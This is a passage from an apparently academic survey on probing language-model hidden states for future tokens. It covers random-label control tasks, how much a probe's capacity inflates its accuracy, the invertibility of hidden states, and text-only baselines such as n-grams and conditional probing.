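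When every example has its own random label, nothing the probe memorises helps on new examples. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used such labels to find the chance level for probes on models that forecast numerical series. With four classes, guessing would give 25 per cent, and on one dataset the probes scored 25.2 or 25.3 per cent at all seven points tested in the model. The small excess probably comes from reporting each probe's best test score during training. Selectivity subtracts this nearly constant control score from the probe's accuracy on the real task, which does not change which layer scores highest, so it adds almost nothing to a comparison of accuracies.

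A control with independent random labels can also fail to reveal overlap between the training and test data. The forecasting models read windows of data that started one time step apart, and the study split these windows at random, so nearly identical windows could appear in both sets. A probe could then predict a real label in the test set by reusing the label of a near-identical training window. The random labels of the two windows are unrelated, so accuracy on the control would stay at chance. Neighbouring positions in a text pose a similar risk for future-token probes. Ma and Rui avoided it by using separate text sequences for training and testing.

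*Cosine Misleads* (2026) randomly assigned an answer from A to D to each of 191 questions in V*Bench, a benchmark for models that handle images and text. The paper attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. This is reasonable if the probe's test set includes questions from its training set. On new questions, even a probe that had memorised every training answer would average 25 per cent.

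The same control doesn't match the label frequencies of the real task. The random answers were equally likely to be A, B, C or D, but A was the real answer to 71 of the 191 questions. A probe that ignored the hidden states and always guessed A would score 37 per cent on the real task and about 25 per cent on the control, giving a selectivity of 12 points.

To measure how well a probe can memorise individual labels, researchers have to test it on its training examples. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) did this with probes on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It shuffled the targets separately within the training, validation and test sets. The probes fitted the random targets in training but stayed at chance on new examples, so their low test scores did not reflect low capacity. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*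 (2026) measures how strongly image classifiers memorise each picture, using accuracy on random labels averaged over 50 training runs. A random label has no relation to its picture, so a network cannot predict it from a general rule.

The way tokens are split between training and test sets can also change the score on the real task. He and colleagues first split the rows of Pythia's output matrix at random. For 37 per cent of the test tokens that belonged to a category, the training set contained another form of the same word, such as "Dog" for "dog". When they instead kept all forms of a word in the same set, the median accuracy across categories in Pythia-160M fell from 0.874 to 0.841 (accuracy here is the average of the scores on tokens inside and outside the category). One category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, fell to 0.5, which is chance, so its earlier success had come entirely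 from having forms of the same word in both sets.

A stricter split between training and test data removes some opportunities for memorisation. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed for factors that affect judgments of blame, such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally. For the stories they built from templates, they trained on seven types of scenario and tested on the eighth, so the probe could not rely on a template it had already seen. A control that gave each scenario type one random label would be useless with this split, because the probe is never tested on a type it was trained on.

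### Three controls from 2026

Three studies from 2026 used controls for specific cues their probes might exploit. Researchers could adapt all three designs to future-token probing, though none of the three was a plain future-token study.

The November study *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* probed for whether a state from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run, and it used two controls for position. The origin control assigns one random label to each position, which corresponds to assigning one random target to each current token. The within-position control shuffles the real labels at each position, which corresponds to the within-token shuffle.

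The results at the main layers, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, were:

| Model | Real AUROC | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

As in the worked example, the probes did better on fixed random labels than on shuffled ones. However, their AUROC on the origin control was far below the 1 that a probe would get if it recognised every position and had learned its label. These linear probes seem to have had only limited success in memorising labels by position.

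The two controls can give selectivities with opposite signs when a probe is weak. On a task about judging causes, the probe on Qwen had an AUROC of only 0.524 with the real labels. Its selectivity was −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. Neither figure is good evidence that the probe detected a signal.

The study also tested each probe on reasoning tasks it wasn't trained on. It dropped the origin control for these tests because the random labels for positions in one task have no relation to those in another. It kept the within-position control, since a probe could still benefit if the same positions tended to succeed in both tasks. The probes barely benefited, with average AUROCs of 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen.

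*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) shuffled labels by whole sequence, so the hidden states from one sequence received all the labels of another, in their original order. The probes read quantities that small models had to track through a sequence: parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), the depth of nested brackets, and the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects.

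This preserves how often each label occurs at each position. It also preserves the relationship between neighbouring labels, which matters for bracket depth because depth changes by exactly one with each bracket. It removes only the connection between each sequence and its own labels.

Jiang compared the control probes with a predictor that knew only the label frequencies at each position. Averaged over ten shuffles and three training runs of the models, the control probes matched it closely:

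| Quantity | Position-only accuracy (%) | Range of average control accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.0 | 49.8–50.2 |
| Bracket depth | 24.2 | 24.2–24.3 |
| Combined rearrangement | 17.7 | 17.5–17.9 |

Real probes reached 100 per cent accuracy on bracket depth. Comparing them with random guessing, which would be right only 9.1 per cent of the time with 11 possible depths, would not have accounted for the help they could get from position. Jiang tested on new sequences, so this control did not measure how well the probes could memorise individual training sequences.

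A future-token control task could pair the hidden states from one text with the targets from another. This would preserve patterns such as a greeting at the start of a letter and repeated words within a text. But it would break the connection between the current token and the target, so it could not replace the within-token shuffle.

An October study by He and colleagues offers a way to deal with rare tokens. They were looking for word categories in the rows of the output matrix, and a classifier might have succeeded by detecting that a category's tokens were unusually common or long. They therefore shuffled the category labels only among tokens that were similar in frequency, length, row size and character type, and that matched in whether they began with a space. In a second control, they replaced each category with a random set of tokens matched on the same features.

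Each control had 20 versions for every category, and the threshold for each category was set so that only about 5 per cent of control results would exceed it. At the start of training, the median accuracy on real categories in Pythia-160M was close to that on the controls. By the end, it was 0.272 above the median threshold, so the matched features did not explain the result.

Researchers studying future tokens could similarly swap targets between examples whose current tokens are about equally common. An example whose current token occurs only once would then have others to swap with, and far fewer examples would keep their real targets. However, this shuffle no longer preserves which targets follow each particular token, so a probe trained on the real targets might outperform one trained on the shuffled targets just by recognising the current token.

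## Do nonlinear probes inflate future-token accuracy?

An MLP probe may outscore a linear probe because it can decode information that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly. It may also score higher because it computes more of the prediction itself, in which case its accuracy overstates how much the model had already computed about future tokens. In theory, this inflation has no limit. In experiments, extra probe capacity has sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes made almost no difference.

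### What an unlimited probe could do

Suppose the hidden state for "in" preserves the whole prompt, "Madison Square Garden is located in". Under greedy decoding, a probe with unlimited capacity could recover the prompt from the state, run its own copy of the language model on it, and predict the token at any offset with perfect accuracy.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that hidden states preserve the prompt: with probability one, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. The theorem covers standard transformers, the type of model behind GPT-J and Llama, that start from random weights and train by gradient descent for any finite number of steps.

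The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states coincide, and gradient descent cannot move the weights to a point where the states do. As a check, the researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer.

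The argument about the unlimited probe follows directly. Let r(s) be the last-token state for prompt s, and let G_k(s) be the token at offset k when the model continues s by greedy decoding. Since no two prompts share a state, there is a function D that recovers each prompt, so D(r(s)) = s. Now define a probe as

P_k(h) = G_k(D(h))

For every prompt, P_k(r(s)) = G_k(D(r(s))) = G_k(s), which is the correct token.

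This probe is 100 per cent accurate at every offset, whether or not the model looks ahead. It would do as well on an early layer, because the layers up to that point form a smaller transformer to which the theorem also applies. It would also do as well on states from an untrained network, because the theorem covers random weights. Accuracy can tell us about the model only if something stops the probe from computing the future tokens itself.

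The theorem shows that D exists, but a probe may not be able to learn it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states at layer 1 were only 0.001 apart, so a probe might have to make extremely fine distinctions. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, but their algorithm read the states at every position and used the model itself to test candidate tokens one position at a time. They leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction by counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

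An MLP probe with one hidden layer can do simple calculations itself, though it cannot run a language model. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* gives an example from PatchTST, a forecasting model that cuts a numerical series into patches and first turns each patch into a vector. The probes predicted three quantities with known formulas, including the volatility of the series. MLP probes with 128 hidden units did about as well on these first vectors as on any later activations, while linear probes did better after further processing. The paper attributes this to the MLP probe's ability to recover the raw patches and apply the formulas itself.

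Most future tokens are much harder to compute than a variance. But some can be predicted by lookup alone, such as "York" after "New", and a small probe can learn many lookups.

### A linear probe can be large

Researchers often choose a linear probe to keep capacity low. When the labels are a whole vocabulary, however, it can be larger than an MLP probe:

| Probe | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
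| Linear, GPT-J | 4,096 × 50,400 | 206 million |
| Linear, Qwen3-32B | 5,120 × 151,936 | 778 million |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, GPT-J | 1,000 × (4,096 + 50,400) | 54 million |
| Linear map into GPT-J's own output step | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |

The MLP probe here is about a quarter the size of the linear probe for the same model. For states with d entries and a vocabulary of V tokens, an MLP probe with m hidden units has m(d + V) weights and a linear probe has dV. On GPT-J, the MLP probe is smaller than the linear probe if it has fewer than about 3,800 hidden units.

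With a yes-or-no target, the MLP probe is instead larger than the linear one. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) used probes on Qwen3.5-9B to predict decisions about an AI agent's memory. The linear probe had 4,097 parameters, and an MLP probe with 256 hidden units had 1,049,089. The rule of thumb that MLP probes are larger than linear ones therefore does not carry over from simple properties to future tokens.

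The number of training examples matters too. If Ma and Rui's 1,000 training sequences had as many examples per sequence as their 200 test sequences, there were about 105,000 training examples. A linear probe of the size needed for GPT-J would have almost 2,000 weights per example. *LightMTP* (2026), which trained linear probes at offsets from 1 to 20, used up to 1.6 million training examples per offset. Even with 1.6 million examples, a probe of the size needed for GPT-J would have about 130 weights per example.

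Rare targets are especially easy for a linear probe to memorise. If a token is the target only once in the training data, the probe can adjust that token's 4,096 weights to fit a single hidden state. This helps on new text only if a similar state occurs with the same target, as it may in a stock phrase or a familiar name.

Pal and colleagues' map into GPT-J's output step restricts this kind of memorisation, because it cannot give a rare token weights of its own.

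### Which limits on capacity work

Hewitt and Liang measured how several ways of limiting a probe's capacity affected its accuracy and selectivity. By default, their nonlinear probes had 1,000 hidden units and their linear probes had no effective limit on rank. They trained both on all 39,832 training sentences without dropout or weight decay, which penalises large weights. They then varied one setting at a time.

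A linear probe can be limited to rank 10 by splitting its weight matrix into two smaller matrices. The first reduces the hidden state to ten weighted sums, and the second uses those sums to score every label. An MLP probe with ten hidden units has the same structure, with a ReLU between the two matrices.

This table gives selectivity for probes on ELMo's layer 1, with accuracy on the real task in brackets. In the last column, Hewitt and Liang used the control task to help them choose a setting for each probe:

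| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Setting chosen with control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 26.0 (97.2) | 29.8 (97.1) | 33.0 (97.0) |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 4.5 (97.3) | 4.1 (97.5) | 16.6 (97.2) |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 4.2 (97.3) | 3.4 (97.4) | 15.4 (97.2) |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 6.6 (89.0) | 16.7 (90.4) | 7.9 (91.0) |
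| Dependency edges, MLP, one hidden layer | −0.7 (92.3) | 0.7 (93.8) | 6.2 (90.5) |
| Dependency edges, MLP, two hidden layers | 1.9 (93.9) | 1.3 (94.7) | 3.0 (92.8) |

For part-of-speech tags, the chosen setting was a rank of 10 or, for the MLP, 10 hidden units. (One passage in the paper gives the MLP's width as 45, but the introduction and the results table give 10.) Cutting the MLP probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, so almost all of the original probe's capacity was unnecessary for the real task.

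The rank-10 linear probe and the ten-unit MLP probe both have 10,690 weights, excluding biases, but the linear probe scored 64.0 per cent on the control task and the MLP probe scored 80.6 per cent. The ten-unit MLP also memorised more than the full linear probe, which has over four times as many weights and scored 71.2 per cent. The number of weights therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a probe can memorise, and the ReLU can matter more.

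Dropout did not reliably make MLP probes more selective. With dropout of 0.4, the one-layer MLP probe became slightly more accurate on the real tags but also improved on the random ones, from 92.8 to 93.4 per cent. Researchers usually add dropout to help a classifier generalise to new data. In this control task, each word keeps the same random label in new text, so a probe that generalises better can also score higher on the control.

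Early stopping had little effect on selectivity for part-of-speech tags, but it improved selectivity for MLP probes on dependency edges. Smaller training sets raised selectivity on tags, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real categories than to memorise random labels. But on dependency edges, they greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay could raise selectivity without much loss of accuracy, but only at the right strength.

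These settings will not transfer directly to future tokens. Ten hidden units were enough to distinguish 45 tags, but distinguishing 50,000 tokens probably takes more. Cutting the training data would also remove every example of many target tokens. Researchers would have to try a range of widths and measure accuracy on the real and control tasks at each.

Hewitt and Liang also examined the errors of ten linear and ten MLP probes. The MLP probes were better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that these probes detected signs of plurality and of a proper noun separately, then combined them into the wrong category. If so, an MLP probe can build a prediction that is not in the model's activations, without memorising particular words. A future-token probe could similarly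 predict "York" by combining signs that the text is about a city and that the next token is "New".

### MLP probes for the answer to a prompt

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of MLP probes with vocabulary-sized outputs. The prompts asked for things like the capital of a country, the colour of an object or the first letter of a word. The target was the first token of the answer, which belongs directly after the prompt, so the results are for offset 1 and are not evidence of planning.

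Nadaf studied how to steer models by adding a vector to their activations. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from any layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the correct token was among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens less than 10 per cent of the time, even at the best layer.

Nadaf trained 1,272 MLP probes on every second layer of six models to test whether the answer was present in a form that the output step could not decode. Each probe had 1,024 hidden units and scored every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained the probes on 80 per cent of the inputs (the words, countries or objects in the prompts) and tested them on the rest. Each probe had a control trained on the same states, but with the answers randomly shuffled among the inputs.

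These are some of the results for top-10 accuracy:

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B IT, first letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country's capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, country's capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
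| Gemma 2 9B IT, object's colour | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 |

Object colour shows how misleading a raw score can be. Across the six models, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The answers came from about eight colours, so a probe can list nearly all of them among its ten guesses, whatever the object is.

The negative selectivity does not support Nadaf's conclusion that none of the decoders could recover the object's colour, because the test is too weak. If ten guesses cover nearly every possible answer, a probe that can decode the colour scores about the same as one that cannot. Top-1 accuracy would have been more informative. The logit lens, which is not trained on the list of colours, reached 0.729 on one of the Gemma models, so at least some colour information was available in that model.

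First letters give a clearer result. Guessing any ten of the 26 letters would cover 38 per cent of them, and the control scored close to this, at 0.346. Gemma's real probe scored 0.912 on words absent from its training data. It cannot have done this by memorising words or by learning which letters are common.

Nadaf tested on new inputs, so these controls measure label frequencies better than memorisation, and the real probes could not benefit from memorised inputs either. Of the 591 probes with a top-10 accuracy of at least 0.95 in training, 426 scored below 0.10 on new inputs. Those low scores were enough to identify the 426 as false positives, though Nadaf presents them as the kind that a control task catches.

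Some of these probes probably failed because the right answers were missing from their training labels. On the base version of Gemma, the MLP probe scored zero on plurals, where the untrained logit lens reached 0.800. It also scored zero on capitals, where the logit lens reached 0.933. Nearly every word has its own plural and every country its own capital, so most of the test answers would have been new to the probe. An output layer trained from scratch cannot learn to predict a token that is never a training target, while the logit lens uses the model's own weights for every token.

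Nadaf describes five of the ten cases, including the first four in the table, as answers the model encodes nonlinearly. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the study did not compare the MLP probes with an ordinary trained linear probe. It instead compared them with the logit lens and a corrected version of it that could only rescale and shift each entry of the state. A trained linear probe can read any direction in the state, including ones the model's output step ignores, so it might have found the first letters too.

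The smaller selectivities may also be inflated. Nadaf chose the layer where the real probe scored best and took the control score from the same layer. Picking the best of 16 or 21 layers tends to favour the real probe, especially with test sets of only about 80 to 150 examples. This bias could not explain a selectivity of 0.57, but it might explain part of a selectivity of 0.11.

### Cases where extra capacity added little

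Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no sign that MLP probes could easily work out future tokens for themselves. They trained a model with over 300 million parameters on sequences from an artificial grammar, then trained a separate MLP probe for each offset. Each probe read the hidden states from every layer and every position in the prefix, up to about 590,000 numbers for a 24-token prefix, and chose among 32 possible tokens. The probes were clearly better than chance only for the next token. If they could easily work out future tokens themselves, they should have succeeded at longer offsets too, even if the model did not look ahead.

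This result shows that a large, nonlinear probe does not automatically decode distant tokens, but the states may still have held information about them. Using a different measure, based on compressed summaries of the states, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the prefix still shared some information with the model's state ten tokens later, though only about a fifth as much as at the start. The probes may have had too many inputs to learn from. Random choices in the grammar may also make later tokens hard to predict from any state.

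The researchers did not run linear probes. They argue that a linear probe is a special case of an MLP probe, so their results set an upper bound for linear ones. Because a wide enough MLP can represent any linear probe, the best possible MLP is at least as accurate. But training may not find that MLP, and an MLP can overfit more, so a linear probe could still do better on new text. The researchers also did not report a control task, so their experiment doesn't show how much the MLP probes could memorise.

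Jiang compared linear and MLP probes directly, on small models that tracked parity and bracket depth. The MLP probes had 256 hidden units. At the main layers, they were never more than 0.75 percentage points more accurate on average:

| Quantity and model | Linear accuracy (%) | MLP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Parity, transformer | 99.93 | 99.95 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 99.94 | 100.00 |
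| Bracket depth, transformer | 99.21 | 99.96 |

The linear probes were already so accurate that the MLP probes could do little better. At the first layer of the Mamba model, bracket depth was harder to read, and the MLP probe was about 6 points better than the linear probe. (Mamba is a type of language model that updates a running memory instead of looking back over earlier positions.) Jiang suggests that the model encodes depth partly nonlinearly at the first layer and makes it linear in later ones. The MLP probe might also have computed some of the depth itself from simpler information.

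Another of Jiang's experiments is a better test of whether an MLP probe can score well on information the model doesn't represent. One group of models learned to predict the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, which determines which closing bracket can legally come next. Another group received the same sequences but learned to predict only how deeply the brackets were nested. Jiang probed both groups for the bracket's type. In the test examples, neither the counts of earlier brackets nor the last four tokens gave any clue to the type, so guessing from either would be right half the time.

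At the third of four layers, the results were:

| What the transformer learned to predict | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the open bracket | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Whether nesting was deep or shallow | 0.560 | 0.525 |

The input determined the right answer in both cases, so a probe with unlimited capacity could have found it in either model. These MLP probes found it only in the model that had learned to track it. The targets were properties of the text so far, and the models were small, so similar probes on future tokens in a large model might behave differently. But the result is good evidence that a probe with one modest hidden layer cannot do every calculation that a language model can.

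### Telling inflation from nonlinear encoding

Li and Subramani define a measure that compares the two types of probe, which they call the linear separability gap:

gap = selectivity of MLP probe − selectivity of linear probe

They interpret a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. Rearranging the formula shows a problem with this:

gap = (gain in real accuracy) − (gain in control accuracy)

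Each gain is the MLP probe's score minus the linear probe's, and the gap is the gain on real labels minus the gain on random ones. On Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, the gap is 0.1 − 21.6 = −21.5. On dependency edges, where a bilinear probe replaces the linear one, it is 3.3 − 10.6 = −7.3. In both cases, the MLP gained more on random labels than on real ones. Its gain on the real labels may still come from information in the model's representations, and Hewitt and Liang thought the bilinear probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

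How much nonlinear probes inflate accuracy on tokens at offset 2 or beyond is still an open question, because no published work seems to compare linear and MLP selectivity at those offsets. The closest evidence comes from Li and Subramani's work on words and inflections, Nadaf's on the next token, and Jiang's on properties of the text so far.

Existing experiments suggest that an MLP probe will do better than a linear probe on new text if it has memorised pairings that recur there, if it can compute the token from simpler information in the state, or if the model has stored its prediction nonlinearly. They also suggest that it will gain little if a linear probe can already decode the token, or if the calculation is too hard to learn from the training data.

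Even a perfect score from a tiny MLP probe can be ambiguous. Suppose two entries of a hidden state, a and b, are each either +1 or −1. The token at offset 2 is "York" when they are equal and "Orleans" when they differ. A linear probe that reads only these entries can be right for at most three of the four combinations. An MLP probe needs just two hidden units to be right for all four:

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

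This is 2 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ. The model may have chosen a city and stored its choice in this form, or a and b could be two separate facts about the text that only the probe combines. The hidden states would be identical in both cases, so neither accuracy nor selectivity could distinguish them. A probe with two hidden units could memorise very little, so its selectivity would probably be high in both.

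Researchers can still gather evidence for one explanation over the other, for example by gradually widening the MLP probe. If its advantage over a linear probe appears at a small width, while control accuracy is still low, memorisation is an unlikely cause. If the advantage appears only as control accuracy climbs, memorisation could explain it. The control must reward memorisation on the test text, for instance by assigning a random target to each current token.

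Another way is to train the same two probes on a network that isn't expected to predict the future token. This could be an untrained network, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, or one trained for a different purpose on the same text, as in Jiang's. If the MLP probe has just as large an advantage there, the probe is probably computing the prediction itself. If the advantage appears only in the model under study, training has put something useful for the prediction into that model's states. The model may still have stored only the information needed for the prediction, in which case the probe has computed the prediction from it.

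## Can the probe guess the future token from the context it reads?

A probe can predict a future token even if the model has not computed anything about that token. It can decode earlier words from the hidden state and predict the token from them, using patterns of the language learned from its training examples. Control tasks with random labels can detect memorisation but not this strategy, because a probe that uses it does well on the real task and badly on the control.

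In news reports, "said" often comes two tokens after a first name, as in "Maria Lopez said". If the hidden state marks the current token as a first name, a linear probe can learn to use that mark to raise the score of "said" for thousands of names. On a control task that gives each name its own random target, the same probe would have to learn each name's target separately, so it would do much worse. Its selectivity would be high, although the model may have predicted nothing beyond the surname.

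### How much context the hidden states hold

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how precisely a word's vector encodes the words around it. The vectors came from ELMo and BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. For each offset from −3 to +3, they trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units to predict the word at that offset. The probes had 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible answers.

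Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Vectors | The word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer for each | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

BERT had already read the next word, so the 62.3 per cent for that word shows how well the vector stores a neighbouring word and is not evidence of prediction. ELMo's layer 0 depends only on the word itself, so its 12.1 per cent shows roughly how often this probe can guess the next word from the current one.

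Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a probe with this much context may learn standard tasks, such as labelling the grammatical relation between two words, even if the model has no representation of grammar. They call this the context-only hypothesis, meaning that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. In their view, a study that claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and none of the usual baselines can do so. A control task cannot reject it because context does not help predict a random label.

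Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment shows that the context is available, but not that probes for grammar use it. They did not test how well a classifier could do with the neighbouring words alone. Accuracy also drops to 24.2 per cent for words two positions away, so exact words can be recovered reliably only at short range, although they point out that a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, would often be nearly as useful.

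Future-token probes usually read activations from models that see only earlier text. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two such models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, to predict the current token, the three before it and the next one. On ordinary text, the current and previous tokens gradually became harder to decode from Llama 2's states across the layers, while the next token became easier to decode. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the current and previous tokens became harder to decode abruptly, in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. A probe could still use this representation as context.

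### Baselines that see only the text

To find out how much a probe could achieve from context, researchers train or calculate predictors that have no access to the trained model's hidden states. These are the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Baseline | What it can use | What could explain a probe's win, apart from a prediction by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | How often each token occurs | Any information about the text |
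| Current token | The token at the position read | Earlier words |
| N-gram counts | The last few tokens | Words further back, or similarities between phrases |
| Probe on input embeddings | The current token and its similarity to others | Earlier words |
| Probe on an untrained network | A random mixture of the whole prefix | A better summary of the context |
| Text-only predictor | The whole prefix and patterns learned from text | The language model's greater knowledge |

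Even the weakest baseline, the token-frequency model, can be informative when a probe fails to beat it. At offset 8 in general text, Ma and Rui could not distinguish their probes' top-5 accuracy from this baseline's at any layer.

A current-token baseline always guesses the target that most often follows the current token at the chosen offset. In the worked example with tokens A and B, it would be right 76 per cent of the time. Training a probe on targets shuffled among examples with the same current token estimates the same limit on accuracy from the current token alone. Pal and colleagues used a related bigram baseline in *Future Lens*.

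N-gram baselines extend the counts to longer sequences, but these soon become too rare to count reliably. Even for pairs, GPT-J's 50,400 tokens allow about 2.5 billion combinations, and most never occur in any practical sample. A probe may beat the counts just by treating an unfamiliar phrase like a familiar one. A probe on input embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens before the first layer, can also generalise. It can learn that "Tuesday" behaves like "Monday", but it has no access to earlier words unless researchers supply their embeddings too.

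At offset 2, it also makes sense to give the baseline the model's most probable next token, such as "New" after "in". If the probe still does better, the state must help identify "York" in a way that does not depend on "New" alone.

The length of the input vectors can distort these comparisons. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label grammatical relations from ELMo's layer 0, which has 512 numbers per word, and from layer 1, which has 1,024. Layer 1 was better with any amount of training data. They then joined each layer-0 vector to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information. The doubled vectors beat layer 1 with up to 2,048 training examples, but by the end of training layer 1 led by 85.7 per cent to 72.9 per cent.

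An untrained network serves as a control for the possibility that the probe gets its information from any mixture of the prefix. But Kunz and Kuhlmann object that researchers cannot treat the untrained network's states as a trained model's states with only the property of interest removed. Training may just have taught the model to compress the context better, or to keep a more useful part of it.

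A text-only predictor can learn its own way of using the prefix. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made an unusually careful comparison of this kind, although it predicted types of event in a story instead of tokens. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world, with more than one label allowed. At the end of each event, linear probes used the hidden state to predict the labels of events that had not yet begun.

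The text-only predictors received the story up to the same character. A separate embedding model converted this text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, either by embedding it all at once or by averaging the embeddings of its sections. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of linear classifier on these vectors, with the same split of stories into training and test sets.

They scored the predictors by average precision, which is high when the cases that have a label rank above those that do not. A constant guess scores about as high as the label is common. For the next event, the scores averaged over the three labels were as follows, with the first two columns calculated from the gains that Jung and colleagues report:

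| Model | Constant guess | Better text predictor | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The text predictors achieved between 57 and 81 per cent of the probes' gain over a constant guess. Comparing the probes only with label frequencies would not have shown how much of their success the text could account for.

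The probes' remaining advantage was statistically significant in all four models. Events were 344 characters apart on average, so this advantage concerns text well beyond the next token. The probes beat the constant guess up to at least four events ahead in every model, but they never significantly beat both text predictors beyond the next event. With only 100 test stories per model, and fewer at long distances, small advantages could have gone undetected.

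Better text predictors might also narrow the gap at the next event. In three of the four models, embeddings of only the most recent text did better than both main text predictors but worse than the hidden states. Jung and colleagues therefore say their results do not show that the text lacks the information.

When a probe on the hidden state beats a smaller predictor that reads the text, the result shows that the future token is easier to get from the state than from the text, for predictors of that size with that much training. It cannot show that the state contains information missing from the text, because the language model computes the state from the text, and a copy of the model could do the same. The model may have predicted the token, or it may have supplied a fact that the smaller predictor had no chance to learn, such as where Madison Square Garden is.

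### Adding the hidden state to the baseline

Comparing two separate scores can also underestimate what the state contributes. Suppose the current token is enough to predict the future token at 60 per cent of positions, and the model has stored a correct prediction in its state at another 20 per cent. If the state no longer holds the current token, a probe on the state might be right only 20 per cent of the time. It would score 40 points below the baseline, even though the baseline is wrong at every position the probe gets right.

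Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline's information to both probes:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

B is the baseline vector, h is the hidden state, and the square brackets join the two vectors end to end. Perf is the probe's performance on test data. In the second probe, zeros replace the hidden state, so both probes have the same number of inputs. If the combined probe in the example uses both sources fully, it will be right 80 per cent of the time, and adding the state will improve accuracy by 20 percentage points.

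Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2 or only makes words easier to recognise. Hewitt and colleagues used this method to find out, with layer 0 as the baseline. When they simply subtracted the baseline's performance, layer 1 scored 0.20 bits on detailed part-of-speech tags and layer 2 scored 0.16. With conditional probing, the scores were 0.21 and 0.20 bits. Most of layer 1's lead had therefore come from information that was already in layer 0.

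The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether hidden states help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of a model's response to predict whether its final answer would be correct. The baseline combined the hidden state at the end of the prompt with simple features of the response, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, the hidden states over the prompt and response had 0.683, and the two together had 0.758. Subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden states' score gives −0.026, but adding the hidden states to the baseline improves its score by 0.049.

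The same study trained a classifier on the words in the prompt and the 48 tokens, weighted by distinctiveness. Its AUROC was 0.641, about 0.12 below the combined probe's. On a second set of questions, however, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did in comparisons across different questions.

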